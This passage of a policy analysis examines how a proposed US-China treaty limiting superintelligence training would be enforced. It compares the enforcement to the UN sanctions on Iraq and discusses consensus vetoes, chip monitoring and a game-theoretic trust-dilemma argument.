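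This kind of sovereignty is hard to separate from commerce, because France would become independent of American technology by building its own industry. France's likely reaction to the scenario depends on whether the agreement treated French developers fairly. If American companies could keep training models that French companies could not, France would have commercial and legal reasons to object. If the limit applied equally to both countries, France's record over Iraq and Iran suggests that it would punish a clear violation but would not let the United States alone decide that one had occurred.

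Relations between Washington and Beijing would also affect what China was willing to do. The AI summits of mid-2026 showed the two moving further apart, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). No government has yet attacked an AI program or cut off a population's civilian computing, so there is no evidence yet on the predictions about humanitarian concerns and unilateral force.

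### The enforcement terms of the draft treaty

Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China form an Executive Council, which could later admit other countries, and oversee a technical body that would track chips and approve training. If a state tried to build superintelligence, members would start with export controls and then impose economic sanctions. If those failed, they could take other steps to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the program. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition that included both countries could attract nearly every other state.

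The treaty would address some motives better than others. It would do little direct harm to civilians, because it allows uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles and leaves groups of chips equivalent to fewer than sixteen H100s unmonitored. Scher and colleagues propose encouraging states to join by offering them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. That should appeal to governments with a commercial motive if the access is worth more than what the target offers them.

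The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues deals least well with the sovereignty motive. Its restrictions would last until AI was no longer catastrophically dangerous, possibly for decades. Suggested conditions for lifting them include a years-long record of success in making AI safe and a consensus that the methods work. Like the review of Iraq's imports under paragraph 21, these conditions don't define what would be enough to pass. France and Russia would also begin without a seat on the agreement's Council. Scher and colleagues accept that the permanent members of the UN Security Council would join only if it suited their interests, and they leave the membership of the agreement's Council to negotiation.

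The Council would take all new decisions by consensus, so the United States and China could each block any change. Either could keep the training limit in force against the other's wishes, as the United States kept the Iraq sanctions in force with the reverse veto, and either could stop the limit from being lowered. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

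A fixed limit would become less strict if methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls each year to a third of what it was the year before. After two years at that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what previously took 9 × 10²⁴. The treaty would ban the research that produces these gains, but some of it would probably continue in secret. A country that wanted a weaker limit could then get one by blocking every proposal to lower the existing limit.

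Consensus causes the most trouble when the United States or China is the suspect. The Council would approve "challenge inspections", which are visits to a site where a member suspects a violation. If approving one counts as a new decision, either country could block an inspection of its own laboratories. The draft compensates by requiring written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site for any training run above 10²² operations, and by letting each country keep its own means of checking on the other, including satellites and spies.

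Scher and colleagues also expect the United States and China to enforce the treaty in parallel, without waiting for a joint decision. This is realistic, since neither would trust the other to judge its case. But if either country broke the limit, the response would come mainly from the other, acting on its own evidence. Governments that resisted unilateral action over Iraq would have the same objection, and the accused country, unlike Iraq, would have nuclear weapons.

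### Whether shared danger would be enough

Katzke and Futerman think in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that states would need very little enforcement. They argue that a race to build superintelligence would endanger everyone in it, because it could start a war between great powers, produce a system that nobody controls, or give a few people control of the winning state. A government that understood this would want to race only if it expected others to race. They call this a trust dilemma, as distinct from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does.

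Katzke and Futerman illustrate their argument by assigning points to each outcome. If two states both hold back, each gets 10. If both race, each gets 1. On the reading that fits their argument, a state that races alone gets 2 and one that holds back alone gets 0. If p is the chance that the other state holds back, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is above one in nine, so each state needs only about 11 percent confidence that the other will hold back. This is why Katzke and Futerman think even imperfect inspections would be enough.

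The result depends heavily on what a state expects to gain from winning. If a government believed that it could control the new system and valued racing alone at 9 points, it would hold back only if it were at least 50 percent confident that its rival would too. If it valued racing alone at more than 10 points, it would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back.

Katzke and Futerman's example shows that fear can also push states toward building superintelligence. A government thinks that doing so carries a 10 percent risk of disaster. But it sees a 20 percent chance that a rival will build it first, which it considers equally bad, so it goes ahead. Inspections would prevent this only if they lowered the government's estimate of the rival's chance to below 10 percent. Katzke and Futerman assume that states are rational and well informed because advocates of a race assume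 it too, but they do not argue that real governments fit this description.

The shared-danger argument concerns states that might build superintelligence, and it is much less reassuring about states that might supply the builders. A chip supplier decides only whether to sell 12,000 chips, not whether there will be a race, and it can tell itself that the target would get them elsewhere. The supplier keeps all of the profit, while everyone shares the added danger. Shared danger could therefore hold the United States and China to an agreement without stopping a smaller country from undermining it.

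The governments on the Security Council also agreed that an Iraqi nuclear weapon would be dangerous, but disagreed about how much danger remained and what to do about it. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (September 2026) similarly reported analysts as saying that the United States and China shared the risk from AI but were still competing. Shared danger makes it easier to agree on a ban, but members could still argue about whether a particular program broke it, how long to punish the offender and who should pay.

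### Where the Iraq comparison fails

Iraq could not veto UN sanctions against itself, but the United States and China could, and they are among the states best able to break an AI limit. A coalition against either one would have to act outside the Security Council, which would give states that cared about legality a reason not to join. The agreement could avoid a veto by making sanctions start automatically after a violation, as with the snapback of sanctions on Iran. But Russia and China have refused to recognize those sanctions, so states might also ignore automatic sanctions over AI.

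A powerful target could also punish coalition members much more severely than Iraq could. Iraq could cancel a few hundred million dollars of French business, while China or the United States could close a market on which a whole economy depends. The commercial explanation therefore predicts that such a target's closest trading partners would defect early, including countries that had never sold it chips.

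The embargo on Iraq worked by cutting off income that the government needed every month. An AI program needs a large stock of chips, and chips keep working after deliveries stop. China also makes its own AI chips, although it makes fewer than Nvidia and they are less efficient. Scher and colleagues therefore propose that every member locate its larger groups of chips and move them into monitored facilities within 120 days of the treaty taking effect. If the members had done this, the coalition would know how many chips the target had and how long its training run would take. Otherwise, it might ban sales to a country that already had enough chips.

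Leaks would also matter more than they did with Iraq. Iraq earned billions of dollars from smuggling, but the sanctions still limited what it could buy. An AI program needs to finish only one training run to succeed. A coalition that blocked 90 percent of its attempts to buy chips might delay the program by a few months, or not at all if the remaining 10 percent was enough.

The biggest difference from Iraq is that the coalition would have much less time. Russia's resistance to smart sanctions in 2001 and 2002 lasted longer than the target's entire forty-week run. There would be no time to commission a mortality survey, negotiate a relief program or bargain over contracts one by one. The coalition would need to prepare its compensation fund, civilian exemptions, exit terms and procedure for approving force before the violation, because most of them would take longer to negotiate than the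 target would need to finish its run.

The Iraq record is a better guide to the period before anyone breaks the agreement. A ban lasting decades needs chip controls for just as long, and members would have to keep turning down profitable sales while nothing was visibly going wrong. France, Russia and China began to dissent openly from the Iraq sanctions less than three years after the cease-fire.
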